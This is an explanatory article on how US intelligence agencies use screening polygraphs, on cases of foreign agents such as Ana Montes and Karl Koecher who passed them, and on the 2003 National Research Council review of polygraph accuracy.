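# Polygraph screening and spies recruited before they were hired

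## How a screening polygraph works

A polygraph, often called a lie detector, records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. American intelligence agencies have used it for decades to look for spies among their applicants and staff. Yet several people passed the test even though they were already working for a foreign intelligence service when an agency hired them.

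A penetration agent is a person who works inside an institution while secretly serving a hostile intelligence service. A pre-recruited agent is a penetration agent who was already serving the hostile service when the institution hired them. For example, Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Belén Montes in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, and she started work at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in September 1985, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). An officer who joins in good faith and begins selling secrets ten years later is a penetration agent but not a pre-recruited one.

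A screening polygraph is a test that an agency gives to applicants or staff when it is not investigating a particular offence. Police forces, by contrast, use polygraphs on suspects after a crime.

### The instrument and the interview

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review that grew out of a dispute over polygraph testing at the US Department of Energy, describes one of the department's screening examinations from start to finish. The examiners put one air-filled tube round the upper chest and another round the abdomen to track breathing. Plates on two fingers measured the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises as a person sweats. A blood-pressure cuff on the upper arm tracked the heart and circulation. A computer recorded the signals as traces, which examiners still call a chart because pens once drew them on moving paper.

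The former CIA examiner Trabue recalls in *The Evolution of CIA Polygraphy* that the agency's 1972 machine already monitored breathing, sweat glands and heart activity. Later models added digital recording, a second breathing sensor and a body movement sensor. Practitioners hold that a person's body responds more strongly when the person lies than when they tell the truth. They do not claim that any of the traces measures lying itself, and none does, so the examiner has to compare responses to different questions.

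Before the test, the examiner interviews the person being tested, which can take from half an hour to two hours or more. The examiner obtains consent, explains the machine and goes through every question, so that none comes as a surprise and both people understand them the same way. The interview is also the first chance to confess. Examiners encourage people to correct earlier statements, and some people make an admission that ends the examination before the machine has recorded anything.

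In many versions, the examiner also uses the interview to try to convince the person that the machine will catch any lie, often with a short demonstration called a stimulation test. The person picks a playing card or a number, answers "no" when asked about each option, and then sees the examiner identify the lie from the chart. The National Research Council found that in some versions the deck is stacked, so the examiner already knows the answer. By the test's logic, the demonstration should help because a liar who fears detection should respond more strongly than one who does not.

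The recorded part is short by comparison. The person answers "yes" or "no" to a series of questions for four to seven minutes, rests while the examiner lets the air out of the cuff, and then answers another series. At the Energy Department, an examination that raised no problems took about two and a half hours in all.

### The questions and the inference

A relevant question asks about the conduct the test is meant to detect, such as "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?" The oldest format, the relevant-irrelevant test, compares responses to these questions with responses to neutral ones, such as "Is today Friday?" This comparison is weak because an accusation of spying may disturb a loyal person more than a neutral question would. The format also has no standard procedure for choosing questions or scoring charts, and the National Research Council judged it unsuitable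 for scientific evaluation. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was still using it for screening in 2003.

Most later formats use comparison questions instead. A comparison question is meant to unsettle truthful people, and the examiner compares the response to it with the response to the relevant question. Examiners try to produce this effect in two ways. In a probable-lie test, the examiner asks something like "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" and steers the person towards "no", assuming that the answer is false or at least makes the person uneasy. In a directed-lie test, the examiner tells the person to lie, for instance by denying that they ever lied before the age of twenty.

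Examiners assume that a truthful person can deny espionage without much anxiety but worries about the comparison question, and so responds more strongly to it. They assume that a spy responds more strongly to the question about espionage because he or she has far more to lose on it. They therefore treat a stronger response to the relevant question as a sign of deception and a stronger response to the comparison question as a sign of truthfulness. Because each person's responses are compared with each other, general nervousness should in principle cancel out.

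The test depends on those two assumptions about which questions worry loyal employees and which worry spies. A loyal employee who is more frightened by the word "espionage" than by a question about petty theft will look like a liar. A spy who is calm about espionage, or who can deliberately produce a strong response to the comparison question, will look truthful.

### Scoring, and what follows a poor result

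Examiners score the chart numerically. In the most common systems, they compare the responses to a relevant question and a comparison question, one bodily measure at a time, and score each comparison from +3 to −3. They then add up the scores and compare the total with preset cut-offs. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice* (2006) lists four possible verdicts: deception indicated, no deception indicated, inconclusive, and no opinion, which often means the person stopped the test early. A supervisor reviews the record and issues the final opinion.

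Suppose an agency tests 1,000 people, 5 of whom are spies. In the study of diagnostic tests, the base rate is the share of people tested who are what the test looks for, in this case 5 in 1,000, or half of one per cent. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive people who fail the test; if 4 of the 5 spies fail, it is 80 per cent. The fifth spy is a false negative, a deceptive person who passes. A loyal clerk who fails because the questions frighten her is a false positive, a truthful person whom the test flags as deceptive.

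The threshold is the score above which a result counts as a fail, if higher scores mean stronger signs of deception. Suppose the agency fails everyone who scores above 10, and the clerk scored 12. If the agency raises the threshold to 15, she passes, but so does a spy who scored 13, and sensitivity drops to 60 per cent. With a test of given accuracy, an agency can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The National Research Council stressed that thresholds are policy choices and found that the agencies it spoke to were largely unaware of this. It also suspected that examiners could shift the threshold without changing the scoring rules, by making the session friendlier or more hostile and so affecting how strongly people respond.

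A poor score leads to more questioning. The examiner may say, for example, "You seem to be having a problem in the area of" foreign contacts, and ask whether the person can think of a reason. If the person misunderstood the question, the examiner explains it and runs the series again. The person may also offer an explanation that the examiner accepts, or admit to something. If the response is still unexplained, the examiner can press harder or move to a test on that single issue.

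The outcome of an examination therefore depends partly on interrogation. FBI officials told the National Research Council that they might reject an applicant for admitting a disqualifying act, for revealing something left off the application form, for behaviour that suggested an attempt to beat the test, or for the chart score. Only the chart score depends unambiguously on what the instrument recorded.

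People who score badly get extra scrutiny. At the Energy Department, examiners ended the session when those present agreed that a chart showed no deception, subject to a final quality check. The National Research Council compared screening to airport X-rays, where staff correct some false alarms by opening suspicious bags, but this doesn't help them find a dangerous object that the X-ray missed. The extra scrutiny likewise misses a spy who passes the polygraph.

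### What the tests ask about

Agencies distinguish screening tests by the topics they cover. A counterintelligence-scope polygraph is a screening polygraph limited to questions on espionage, sabotage, leaks of secrets and foreign contacts. The Defense Department's directive in force at the time of the Montes review permitted six questions, which the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General set out in its sixth finding:

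- whether the person has ever engaged in espionage or sabotage against the United States
- whether the person knows of anyone who is doing so
- whether anyone has ever approached the person to give or sell classified material to unauthorised people
- whether the person has ever given or sold such material
- whether the person knows of anyone who has
- whether the person has had unauthorised contact with representatives of a foreign government.

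The list of questions suits current employees better than applicants. An applicant who has been recruited by a foreign service but has not yet handled secrets can truthfully deny passing any on. For that applicant, the test depends mainly on the questions about espionage and foreign contacts.

The official scope has since widened. *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), adds terrorism, the unauthorised removal of classified information and deliberate damage to government information or defence systems. It also defines an "expanded scope" test, which covers all the counterintelligence topics plus crime, drugs and false statements on security forms. Many agencies knew this test as the full-scope polygraph. At the Justice Department in 2006, applicants took the full-scope test and serving staff took the counterintelligence-scope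 test.

The Test of Espionage and Sabotage is a question format that an agency can use to carry out a counterintelligence-scope examination, as the Energy Department normally did. The Defense Department's polygraph school developed it as a directed-lie test, which repeats a series of relevant and comparison questions on espionage, sabotage, unauthorised foreign contacts and unauthorised disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that in October 2006 the department began requiring a specific cause for screening.

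### Known incidents and generic questions

When investigators know that a bomb went off at a certain place on 12 June, they can ask a suspect whether he planted it. The question has one meaning, and the suspect knows whether "no" is a lie. A screening examiner has no known event to ask about, so must ask generic questions, such as whether the examinee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person.

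Generic questions cause two problems. First, people differ in what they think the question covers. One employee may recall carrying a badly wrapped secret report outside a secure area for a minute and respond strongly, while a colleague who did the same gives it no thought. Second, some analysts argue that a vague question about a lifetime of conduct resembles a comparison question, which would make the difference between responses to the two kinds of question harder to interpret.

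The Energy Department's results show how unclear the target of screening could be. Of the first 2,000 people it tested, 85 showed significant responses that called for more testing, and the department cleared all of them after they admitted minor infractions, such as "pillow talk". Officials told the National Research Council that the programme was looking for serious breaches. By that standard, all 85 were false positives, unless some had hidden something worse. The examiners seemed to count them as successes. But if detecting a minor infraction is a success, everyone who had committed one and passed was a false negative. Officials had also said that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one. The committee found no clear and stable agreement in any agency on what a screening test is supposed to detect.

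Testing job applicants requires a further assumption. The employer wants to know what an applicant may do later but can ask only about what the applicant has already done, so it has to assume that someone who lies about, say, past drug use is more likely to betray secrets in future. The National Research Council found no plausible theory to support this assumption. The assumption is unnecessary only for applicants whom a foreign service has already recruited, because that tie exists when the examiner asks about it. In principle, an applicant test has the best chance of finding this kind of spy.

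### Why examiners cannot test for hidden knowledge

Another kind of polygraph test, the concealed information test, checks whether a suspect recognizes facts that only the culprit and the investigators know, instead of using the usual comparison questions. In a burglary case, the examiner might ask whether the burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. Guilty and innocent suspects will both deny every option, but the burglar should respond most strongly to the true one.

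An innocent person cannot tell which item is the true one, which gives the format some protection against false positives. If their responses are random, they will respond most strongly to the true item in a set of five about one time in five, and in three out of three such sets about one time in 125.

The examiner must know the right answer to write the questions, and in ordinary screening there is no known answer. An agency that could include an applicant's real handler (the officer who directs an agent) in a list of five names would already have a case against that applicant. The National Research Council recognised an intermediate situation, in which investigators suspect a fairly large group of people of links to a known terrorist organisation. They can ask about leaders and places that only insiders would recognise because they already know a good deal about the organisation, but they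 would not detect links to another group this way.

### Applicants, staff and informants

Agencies give the test on three main occasions, the first of which is hiring. The Justice Department's four polygraph programmes carried out about 49,000 examinations in the fiscal years 2002 to 2005, 57 per cent of them for pre-employment screening. In 2005 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the NSA and all the intelligence agencies outside the Defense Department tested civilian applicants, but the DIA did not. Someone whom a foreign service had already recruited could therefore join the DIA without a polygraph and first face one as an established employee.

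The second occasion comes during employment. ODNI's 2020 rules allow agencies to repeat the counterintelligence-scope test at regular or irregular intervals for as long as a person has access to secrets. Trabue recalls that most CIA testing in the 1970s was for applicants and operations abroad, and that the agency retested staff and contractors more after the many espionage cases of the 1980s. Serving staff still take polygraph tests. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, published in September 2026, O'Neill draws on a 27-year CIA career to warn that such tests can appear to give certainty.

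The third group is foreign informants, who are not agency employees. Some offer the agency secrets, and its officers recruit others abroad. In 1972 almost a third of the CIA's polygraph posts were at overseas offices, where examiners helped establish whether recruited spies were genuine. An informant may still be loyal to the service he claims to betray and pass on only what that service wants the Americans to believe.

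## Foreign agents who passed the test

Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba at the DIA, is the best-documented agent to have passed a screening polygraph. There is much less evidence on four other cases. The CIA also tested its informants abroad, and some of the Cubans among them passed while secretly working for Havana.

### Ana Montes

Montes did not take a polygraph to get her job, although people often mistakenly say she passed one. The DIA did not test applicants in 1985, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that she knew this when she applied. Her only known test before her arrest was in March 1994, when she was already an established employee.

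A Cuban intelligence official recruited Ana Montes over dinner in New York in December 1984. In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba through Madrid and Prague. She applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency in June and started work there on 30 September, when the agency was still setting up its polygraph unit.

It is unclear whether Montes chose the DIA because it did not polygraph applicants. She also applied to a research division of the Library of Congress, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the Naval Investigative Service, which rejected her. The inspectors list no application to the CIA or the NSA, both of which polygraphed applicants. Montes always denied that the Cubans had told her where to apply, but during plea negotiations in early 2002 her lawyer said they had steered her to the DIA and helped with her application.

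The evidence that Ana Montes passed a polygraph is strong. The inspectors headed their account "Montes Encounters and Beats the Polygraph", although censors removed the date of the test from the public version. Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who identified her, wrote in his 2007 book *True Believer* that she completed a counterintelligence-scope test in March 1994, "seemingly with flying colors". *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph* (2016), an article on the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org, quotes the passage. Popkin (2013), in a profile for *The Washington Post Magazine*, also dates the test to 1994. *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once* (Johnson, 2002) had already reported her lawyer's confirmation that she passed, though the lawyer did not know the date.

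She took the test eight and a half years after the DIA hired her and more than nine years after Cuba recruited her. Her case is evidence about retesting serving staff, and it can't show how she would have done as an applicant.

By 1994 Ana Montes had much more to hide than she would have had in 1985. From about January 1986 she met Cuban handlers in the Washington area every two or three weeks, and for some years she had a close friend who was also a Cuban agent. Defense Department rules allowed six questions, and she could not truthfully deny espionage, knowledge of another spy or unauthorised contact with a foreign government. The questions about giving or selling classified "materials" may have been easier for her, because she memorised what she read and never took a document home.

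Her polygraph charts apparently no longer exist, so nobody can check whether her responses looked truthful, whether the examiner misread them or whether she was manipulating them. The DIA kept written reports of polygraph results in employees' security files but kept the charts for only 90 days, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. If the agency followed this rule, it destroyed hers by the summer of 1994. The inspectors wrote that the charts "may have provided valuable insight" for comparison with the tests she had to take after her arrest, which implies that the charts were already gone.

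Background investigations also failed to catch her. One that ended in June 1986 raised concerns about her honesty, but the DIA still cleared her for its most sensitive material. In two long interviews in 1991, she admitted giving a false date for an incident in her past because she had feared the DIA would not hire her, and she denied any involvement with hostile intelligence. A reviewer noted her tendency to "twist the truth", but the agency renewed her access. Another reinvestigation, completed in March 1997, found no security concerns.

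Montes was also willing to take a second test. In September 2000 she applied for a fellowship that required a polygraph at the National Intelligence Council, a body that advises the head of US intelligence. The council accepted her, but the DIA's director froze all outside assignments in February 2001 and officials postponed the test. Investigators suspected her by then, so the test would have shown how she responded while they were building a case against her.

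Investigators identified Montes without the help of the polygraph. By 1998 they were searching for an unidentified Cuban agent inside the US government. According to Popkin, Carmichael learned some of the FBI's clues in September 2000, including the agent's purchase of a Toshiba laptop. He and a colleague compared the clues with DIA personnel records, found more than a hundred possible matches, and reached Montes's name after checking about twenty.

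Carmichael had interviewed Ana Montes in 1996, after a colleague reported her. He thought she was lying, but she explained everything away and he closed the case. When she came under suspicion again, FBI agents secretly searched her flat and found a laptop and a shortwave radio. They arrested her on 21 September 2001. A Defense Department counterintelligence official later told inspectors that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

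### Polygraph training in Cuba

Montes had probably prepared for a polygraph before she applied to the DIA. The evidence comes partly from the indictment of Marta Rita Velázquez, a fellow student at Johns Hopkins University who allegedly introduced her to Cuban intelligence. A grand jury returned the indictment in February 2004, and it stayed sealed until April 2013.

*Accused Cuban Agent Marta Rita Velázquez Allegedly Sought Polygraph Training* (2013), also on AntiPolygraph.org, quotes the relevant passage. Prosecutors alleged that the two women were secretly in Cuba in early April 1985 when they asked the intelligence service for "practice" polygraphs, so that they could pass any test they might face for future US government jobs. The passage contains no allegation that the Cubans agreed. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors did allege that the women received other training, including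 how to receive encrypted radio messages.

No court had tested these accusations when the indictment became public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee with Conspiracy to Commit Espionage* includes the standard reminder that Velázquez is presumed innocent. She was then living in Sweden, whose extradition treaty with the United States does not cover espionage, according to ABA Journal's *Law grad's espionage indictment revealed; treaty thwarts extradition*.

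Other accounts go further than the quoted passage. RANE's *The Cuban Spy Network in the U.S. Government* (2013) reports an allegation that the women took practice tests and learned ways to deceive examiners. Popkin writes that Cuban officers taught Montes to fake her way through a polygraph, and that she later told investigators the method involved tensing the sphincter muscles. Her own statements are probably the main source of information about the training. Officials began debriefing her in spring 2002, and her plea agreement required her to answer truthfully.

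Such a technique is meant to strengthen the response to a comparison question. Popkin says it is unknown whether this worked for Montes. She took her test nine years after the training, and without the charts nobody can tell whether she used the technique or needed it.

### Four cases with weaker evidence

Czechoslovak intelligence sent Karl Koecher to the United States in 1965, and the CIA screened him in 1972 before hiring him as a translator. The FBI arrested him in 1984. If he passed, as accounts of the case usually report, he is a better example than Montes of an applicant test failing to detect an agent who had already been recruited.

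CIA policy may have helped Koecher. In 1968 the head of the agency's polygraph unit told John Sullivan, a new examiner, that the agency had only ever rejected applicants who admitted to something disqualifying. Sullivan (2017), in *CIA and the Polygraph*, recalls him adding that it was better to let ten dishonest people through than to accuse an honest one. If the CIA still worked this way in 1972, Koecher only had to avoid admitting anything disqualifying, whatever his charts looked like.

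Larry Wu-tai Chin worked for the CIA and spied for China. The FBI arrested him in 1985, after a Chinese defector provided information about him. Johnson writes in a single sentence that Chin beat the polygraph tests he took, but gives no dates or source, so this is weak evidence. Johnson also does not say whether Chin took the tests as an applicant or as an employee.

Leandro Aragoncillo and Alexander Yuk Ching Ma reportedly passed FBI pre-employment polygraph tests while already spying. Both reports need confirmation from court papers or official statements. Aragoncillo fits the definition of a pre-recruited agent only loosely, because he passed secrets to opposition politicians in the Philippines rather than to an intelligence service.

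Ma, a former CIA officer who spied for China, is also a poor example, because the FBI already suspected him when it hired him in 2004 and did so to watch him. Even if he passed a polygraph, the result did not mislead the FBI into trusting him.

| Agent | Already spying when hired? | Test | Evidence of a pass | Arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Montes (for Cuba) | Yes, recruited December 1984 | DIA counterintelligence-scope test, March 1994 | Strong: official review, DIA investigator and her lawyer | 2001 |
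| Karl Koecher (for Czechoslovakia) | Yes, sent in 1965 | CIA applicant screening, 1972 | Limited: general accounts of the case | 1984 |
| Larry Wu-tai Chin (for China) | Unclear from Johnson | CIA tests, dates not given | Weak: one unsourced sentence in Johnson | 1985 |
| Leandro Aragoncillo (for Philippine politicians) | Reportedly | FBI pre-employment test | Unconfirmed | 2005 |
| Alexander Yuk Ching Ma (for China) | Reportedly, and the FBI suspected him | FBI pre-employment test | Unconfirmed | 2020 |

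### Double agents among the CIA's informants

According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, Cuba ran a "highly effective" programme of double agents from 1978 to 1987. These informants only pretended to work for US intelligence. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, exposed the programme when he defected in 1987 and described his service's operations.

The inspectors did not say how many double agents there were or how they did on polygraphs. *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph* quotes a stronger claim from Carmichael, who wrote that every CIA operation with Cuban agents seemed to have been turned against the agency, as "agent after agent defeated CIA polygraph examinations". But Carmichael worked for the DIA, not the CIA, and the passage contains no figures. The article names one such agent, Cuban interior ministry officer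 Nicolás Sirgado, and says he passed a test given by Trabue, the former CIA examiner.

A similar claim circulates about the CIA's informants in East Germany. Calculating how often the polygraph missed double agents there would also require a count of those agents and a record of their tests.

If Carmichael is right, double agents seem to have been common among the agency's Cuban informants, whereas spies are rare among the employees it screens. So rarity can't explain why the examiners missed so many of the double agents.

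The CIA could in principle estimate the polygraph's miss rate by comparing its old test results with Aspillaga's information. That estimate would probably be too high. The CIA would have dropped some informants who failed, so the double agents still working for it in 1987 were disproportionately those who had passed.

Sullivan, a CIA examiner from 1968 to 1999, gives examples of double agents whom the test did catch. During the Korean War, South Korea sent teams of agents into the North. A new CIA chief arrived in Seoul in 1951 and ordered polygraphs for returning agents and others involved. Examiners found that the Chinese had taken over the operation and that many of the agents were dead or working for the other side.

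In 1979 a CIA polygraph examiner caught a Czech double agent who had trained to beat the test and had worked with the FBI for four years without being detected. Sullivan says that Czech intelligence was the only service giving its agents such training at the time. If so, Cuba must have started this training later, and within six years if it really did train Montes.

Sullivan appears to have been the examiner in the Czech case. In a letter that the Federation of American Scientists published as *A Rejoinder on Polygraph*, he says he caught a trained Czech double agent, and later another double agent, while testing informants handled by the CIA officer Aldrich Ames. He adds that a colleague caught a Soviet-bloc agent who had applied to join the CIA, the kind of spy that pre-employment testing is meant to stop.

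These examples come from an examiner describing his own and his colleagues' successes, and he does not say how many double agents they missed. The examples do show that the polygraph sometimes caught foreign agents, including at least one with training.

### What the list can show

The Montes case alone proves that a foreign agent can pass a screening polygraph, but neither it nor a longer list of similar cases can show how often this happens.

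A recorded pass does not always mean the charts looked truthful. An official told Johnson that Ames's tests had indicated deception but nobody pursued it. Sullivan writes that in the late 1980s the CIA fired seven examiners for rigging tests so that people would pass. Some passes may therefore reflect the examiners' actions more than the instrument's readings.

The list also leaves out agents who passed and were never discovered. Sullivan recalls that many CIA employees took the polygraph only when they joined, even after the agency introduced regular retesting in the mid-1970s, so an agent who passed once might never be tested again.

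Applicants whom the test stopped are missing too. The head of the CIA's polygraph unit told Sullivan in 1968 that the agency turned down 8 per cent of the applicants it tested, and that 92 per cent of those rejections resulted directly from information from the polygraph. That is about 7 in every 100 applicants tested. Some of them may have been foreign agents, but the CIA could reject an applicant for admitting to a crime, for example, without ever learning that he was also a spy.

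The public list of agents who passed omits those the test caught and those who were never discovered, so it can't show how often the test works. Suppose the list names five agents. If the agencies rejected another 45 and no others passed, the test caught 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. If they rejected only five and another ten passed undiscovered, it caught 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent.

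## The 2003 National Academies review of polygraph accuracy

Researchers can measure a miss rate in an experiment because they know who is lying, but they can't get one from a list of known spies. In 2003 a committee of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, published a review of such experiments and of research on real criminal cases. The committee found that polygraph tests about a known incident did much better than guessing, but it found very little sound evidence about screening.

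### Commission and method

The review followed allegations of espionage against Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear scientist at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. The department ordered polygraph tests for scientists in similar positions, according to *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* by people who worked on the review. Soon afterwards, at Congress's request, the department asked the National Research Council to study whether the test worked.

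The committee had to review research on the polygraph's "validity and reliability, in particular for personnel security screening". A test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bathroom scales that always read five kilos too high are reliable but not valid. The committee concentrated on validity because a reliable test is of little use if its results are wrong.

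The review looked for all relevant studies, published or unpublished, and kept those that met its minimum standards. It used 57 of them to estimate accuracy, 50 from laboratories and seven from the field. The field studies drew on the case files of police forces and polygraph examiners. Because there was so little research on screening, the committee had to rely on studies of tests about specific incidents. The minimum standards were not high, and most of the studies that mattered for judging validity fell below the quality that the main US science funders usually require.

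### What the accuracy index measures

The committee summarised each study with an accuracy index, which is the chance that a random deceiver scores as more deceptive than a random truthful person. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two liars score 14 and 8, and five truthful people score 3, 5, 6, 9 and 12. There are ten ways to pair a liar with a truthful person. The liar who scored 14 outscores all five truthful people, and the liar who scored 8 outscores three. The liar has the higher score in eight of the ten pairs, so the index is 0.8.

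The percentage of correct verdicts depends on both the threshold and the base rate, so an index of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of the verdicts will be right. If the examiner fails everyone who scores above 7, both liars fail, but so do two truthful people, and five of the seven verdicts are right. If the examiner fails only people who score above 13, one liar fails and everyone else passes, so six of the seven verdicts are right. The index is 0.8 in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold.

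### Laboratory and field results

In a typical laboratory study, some volunteers commit a mock crime, such as a staged theft, and an examiner then tests them along with volunteers who did nothing. Most of the volunteers were students, military trainees, other employees or people whom employment agencies had recruited. The National Research Council extracted these results:

| | Laboratory | Field |
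|---|---|---|
| Sets of data | 52, from 50 reports | 7 |
| Examinations | 3,099 | 582 |
| Median number of examinations in a set | 48 | 100 |
| Median accuracy index | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Spread of the index | Middle half between 0.81 and 0.91 | All between 0.71 and nearly 1 |

The difference between the two medians is too small to be statistically meaningful.

Results varied widely between studies. When about 10 per cent of truthful people failed, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43 per cent in one laboratory study to 100 per cent in others. Small samples explain some of this variation, since only five of the laboratory sets included as many as 100 people. The committee looked for other explanations with little success. Accuracy was not related to the size of the study, its quality or who paid for it. It had not improved over the years and, if anything, had fallen. Concealed information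 tests had a median accuracy index of 0.88, against 0.85 for tests with comparison questions, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the test works equally well on everyone. Three studies found that psychopaths were neither easier nor harder to catch than other people. In a set of training examinations at the Defense Department's polygraph school, truthful African Americans failed significantly more often than truthful white people, but no research report on those data was available. Another set of 375 examinations at the school showed no reliable difference in accuracy between the two groups.

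### Why these figures are probably too high

The committee concluded that laboratory and field studies overstate how accurate incident tests are in practice, though it could not say by how much.

In a laboratory study, a student who lies about a mock theft has little to lose. Examiners argue that such studies therefore underestimate accuracy, because a guilty suspect in a real case has more to fear from the relevant question and should respond to it more strongly. But an innocent suspect may also fear a false accusation and respond strongly to the same question, which would produce more false positives. Only one of the laboratory studies of incident testing gave people a serious stake in the result, and it was too small to settle the matter.

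The committee gave more weight to experience in medicine, where diagnostic tests rarely do as well in general use as in their first trials. Early trials tend to use clear-cut cases, expert staff and well-maintained equipment. Laboratory studies of the polygraph have the same advantages, and they also test people during or just after the event, before memories and feelings have faded.

Field studies have real stakes, but researchers have difficulty establishing who was lying. Many rely on confessions, which can hide the test's mistakes. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a test that is no better than tossing a coin. Fifty fail, the police interrogate them, and ten confess. The other fifty pass and are not interrogated, so none confesses. A researcher who counts only confirmed cases will find ten guilty people, all of whom failed, and conclude that the test catches every liar. The psychologist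 William Iacono published a thought experiment along these lines in 1991.

Examiners in field cases also tend to know something about the evidence. An examiner who expects a suspect to be guilty may ask the questions differently or read an unclear chart as deceptive. If the suspect is guilty, the examiner's prior knowledge makes the polygraph look more accurate than it is. There is little research on how often this happens. In one experiment, expectations changed how examiners scored charts previously judged inconclusive, but not how they scored clear ones. Another experiment, with only 28 examinations, found no effect.

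### From incidents to screening

All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, although four simulated screening by asking general questions after a mock incident. Even these simulations were much simpler than real screening. A volunteer who has just destroyed a document on a researcher's instructions knows exactly what the examiner is looking for, while an employee who has handled secrets for twenty years may have to decide whether a half-forgotten lapse counts. Often about half of the people tested in incident studies are guilty, and examiners may behave differently in screening, where they expect almost everyone to be innocent.

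Three of the four simulations gave poor results. In a 1989 study by Barland, Honts and Barger, examiners missed 66 per cent of the guilty people in the first experiment. They may have done somewhat better than that, because the researchers counted a guilty person as missed if he or she failed the first test, refused to confess and then passed a second. Two small pilot studies of pre-employment tests were in the bottom quarter of all the studies for accuracy. The fourth simulation, of the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, gave much better results.

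Screening studies also disagreed about whether examiners can tell which question a person lied about. In several, examiners could identify who had lied but not which answers were false. The committee pointed out that this contradicts the test's basic assumption that a strong response to a question means the person lied in answering it. It also weakens the questioning that follows a poor result. A spy might respond most strongly to the question about leaks, admit to discussing work at home, and satisfy the examiner without having to explain a foreign contact.

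The committee found only one study of real screening. Between 1995 and 1997, examiners tested 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's international airport. The relevant questions covered past convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, not espionage. The accuracy index was 0.81, well above chance but again in the bottom quarter. The study did not meet the committee's minimum standards, and the examiners judged the charts by general impression, so other examiners might have reached different verdicts.

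### The Test of Espionage and Sabotage

The Energy Department's usual screening test had the best results of the four simulations. An undated study by Reed, at the Defense Department's polygraph school, gave it an accuracy index of 0.90. About 85 per cent of the deceptive people and about 22 per cent of the truthful ones failed.

The American Polygraph Association (1997) published a related study that the school had completed in June 1995. It did not meet the committee's standards and was not among the 57, but it shows in detail how such research worked. An employment agency recruited 306 local people, and the researchers assigned about a third of them to play spies. Each mock spy acted out one of four scenarios:

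- **Espionage:** one person stole a classified document from an office and gave it to another, who left it in a parked vehicle.
- **Sabotage:** the person shredded a classified document or cut up a computer disk.
- **Unauthorised contact:** the person met a "German agent" in a car, who asked for classified information.
- **Unauthorised disclosure:** a man who seemed to be mending a window screen tried to get the person to talk about a classified briefing.

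The mock spies received $100 for their crimes and had to give the money back afterwards. Eighteen government examiners then tested everyone without knowing who was guilty. They asked, for example, "Have you committed an act of espionage during this project?"

Each examiner used one of three formats. Two were versions of the format that most Defense Department agencies then used for counterintelligence-scope tests, one with probable-lie comparison questions and the other with directed-lie ones. The third was the new Test of Espionage and Sabotage, which asked about two topics at a time and followed a more standard script. With inconclusive results left out, the examiners' verdicts were:

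| Format | Mock spies who failed | Truthful people who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Espionage and Sabotage | 25 of 30 (83%) | 48 of 54 (89%) |
| Older format, probable-lie | 15 of 27 (56%) | 61 of 64 (95%) |
| Older format, directed-lie | 17 of 29 (59%) | 59 of 62 (95%) |

The older format was standard in most of the Defense Department when Ana Montes took her test in 1994. If the DIA used it, her pass needs no special explanation, since more than 40 per cent of the mock spies who took it also passed, with no training from a foreign service. The comparison is rough, because she had far more at stake than they did.

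The new test's results look better than they should. The researchers left out eight truthful people who had failed, because two evaluators agreed that these people had a good explanation for their responses. Five of the eight had taken the new test. Counting those five raises the share of truthful people who failed it from 11 to 19 per cent.

The committee found the same bias in all three of the school's studies of the test, including Reed's. The mock spies were told to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so an examiner who failed someone soon learned whether the verdict was right. If it was wrong, the examiner could look for a reason to excuse the result. Nobody looked for innocent explanations of the mock spies' responses, although some mock spies may also have failed for reasons unrelated to their lies.

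### The committee's conclusions

The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can distinguish lying from truth-telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". This conclusion applies to people like those in the studies, who had no training in beating the test. The committee said the evidence did not allow a precise estimate of accuracy.

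The National Academies committee concluded that polygraph accuracy in screening was "almost certainly lower" than in field tests about specific incidents. It judged the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak". Nearly a century of research gave little reason to expect extremely high accuracy, because every response the polygraph records can have causes other than lying. The committee also found essentially no evidence on whether the test adds anything to what an agency can learn by other means, such as a background investigation.

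Federal agencies give polygraph tests to thousands of people a year, but they did not collect the results in a form that allowed anyone to measure the test's accuracy. The committee concluded that the test was not accurate enough for the agencies to rely on in screening their staff. That conclusion depends on both the accuracy figures and how rare spies are.

### The profession's answer and the critics' reply

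The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body for examiners, responded by tightening its rules. From 2012 it required members to use techniques supported by published evidence, and in 2011 it set up a committee to find out which ones qualified. Gougler, Nelson and colleagues pooled 38 studies with 3,723 examinations in *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*. They reported an average accuracy of 89 per cent for tests on a single issue and 85 per cent for tests that cover several separate issues, as screening tests do. For the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, by then also known as the Directed Lie Screening Test, the figure was 84 or 86 per cent, depending on the scoring method.

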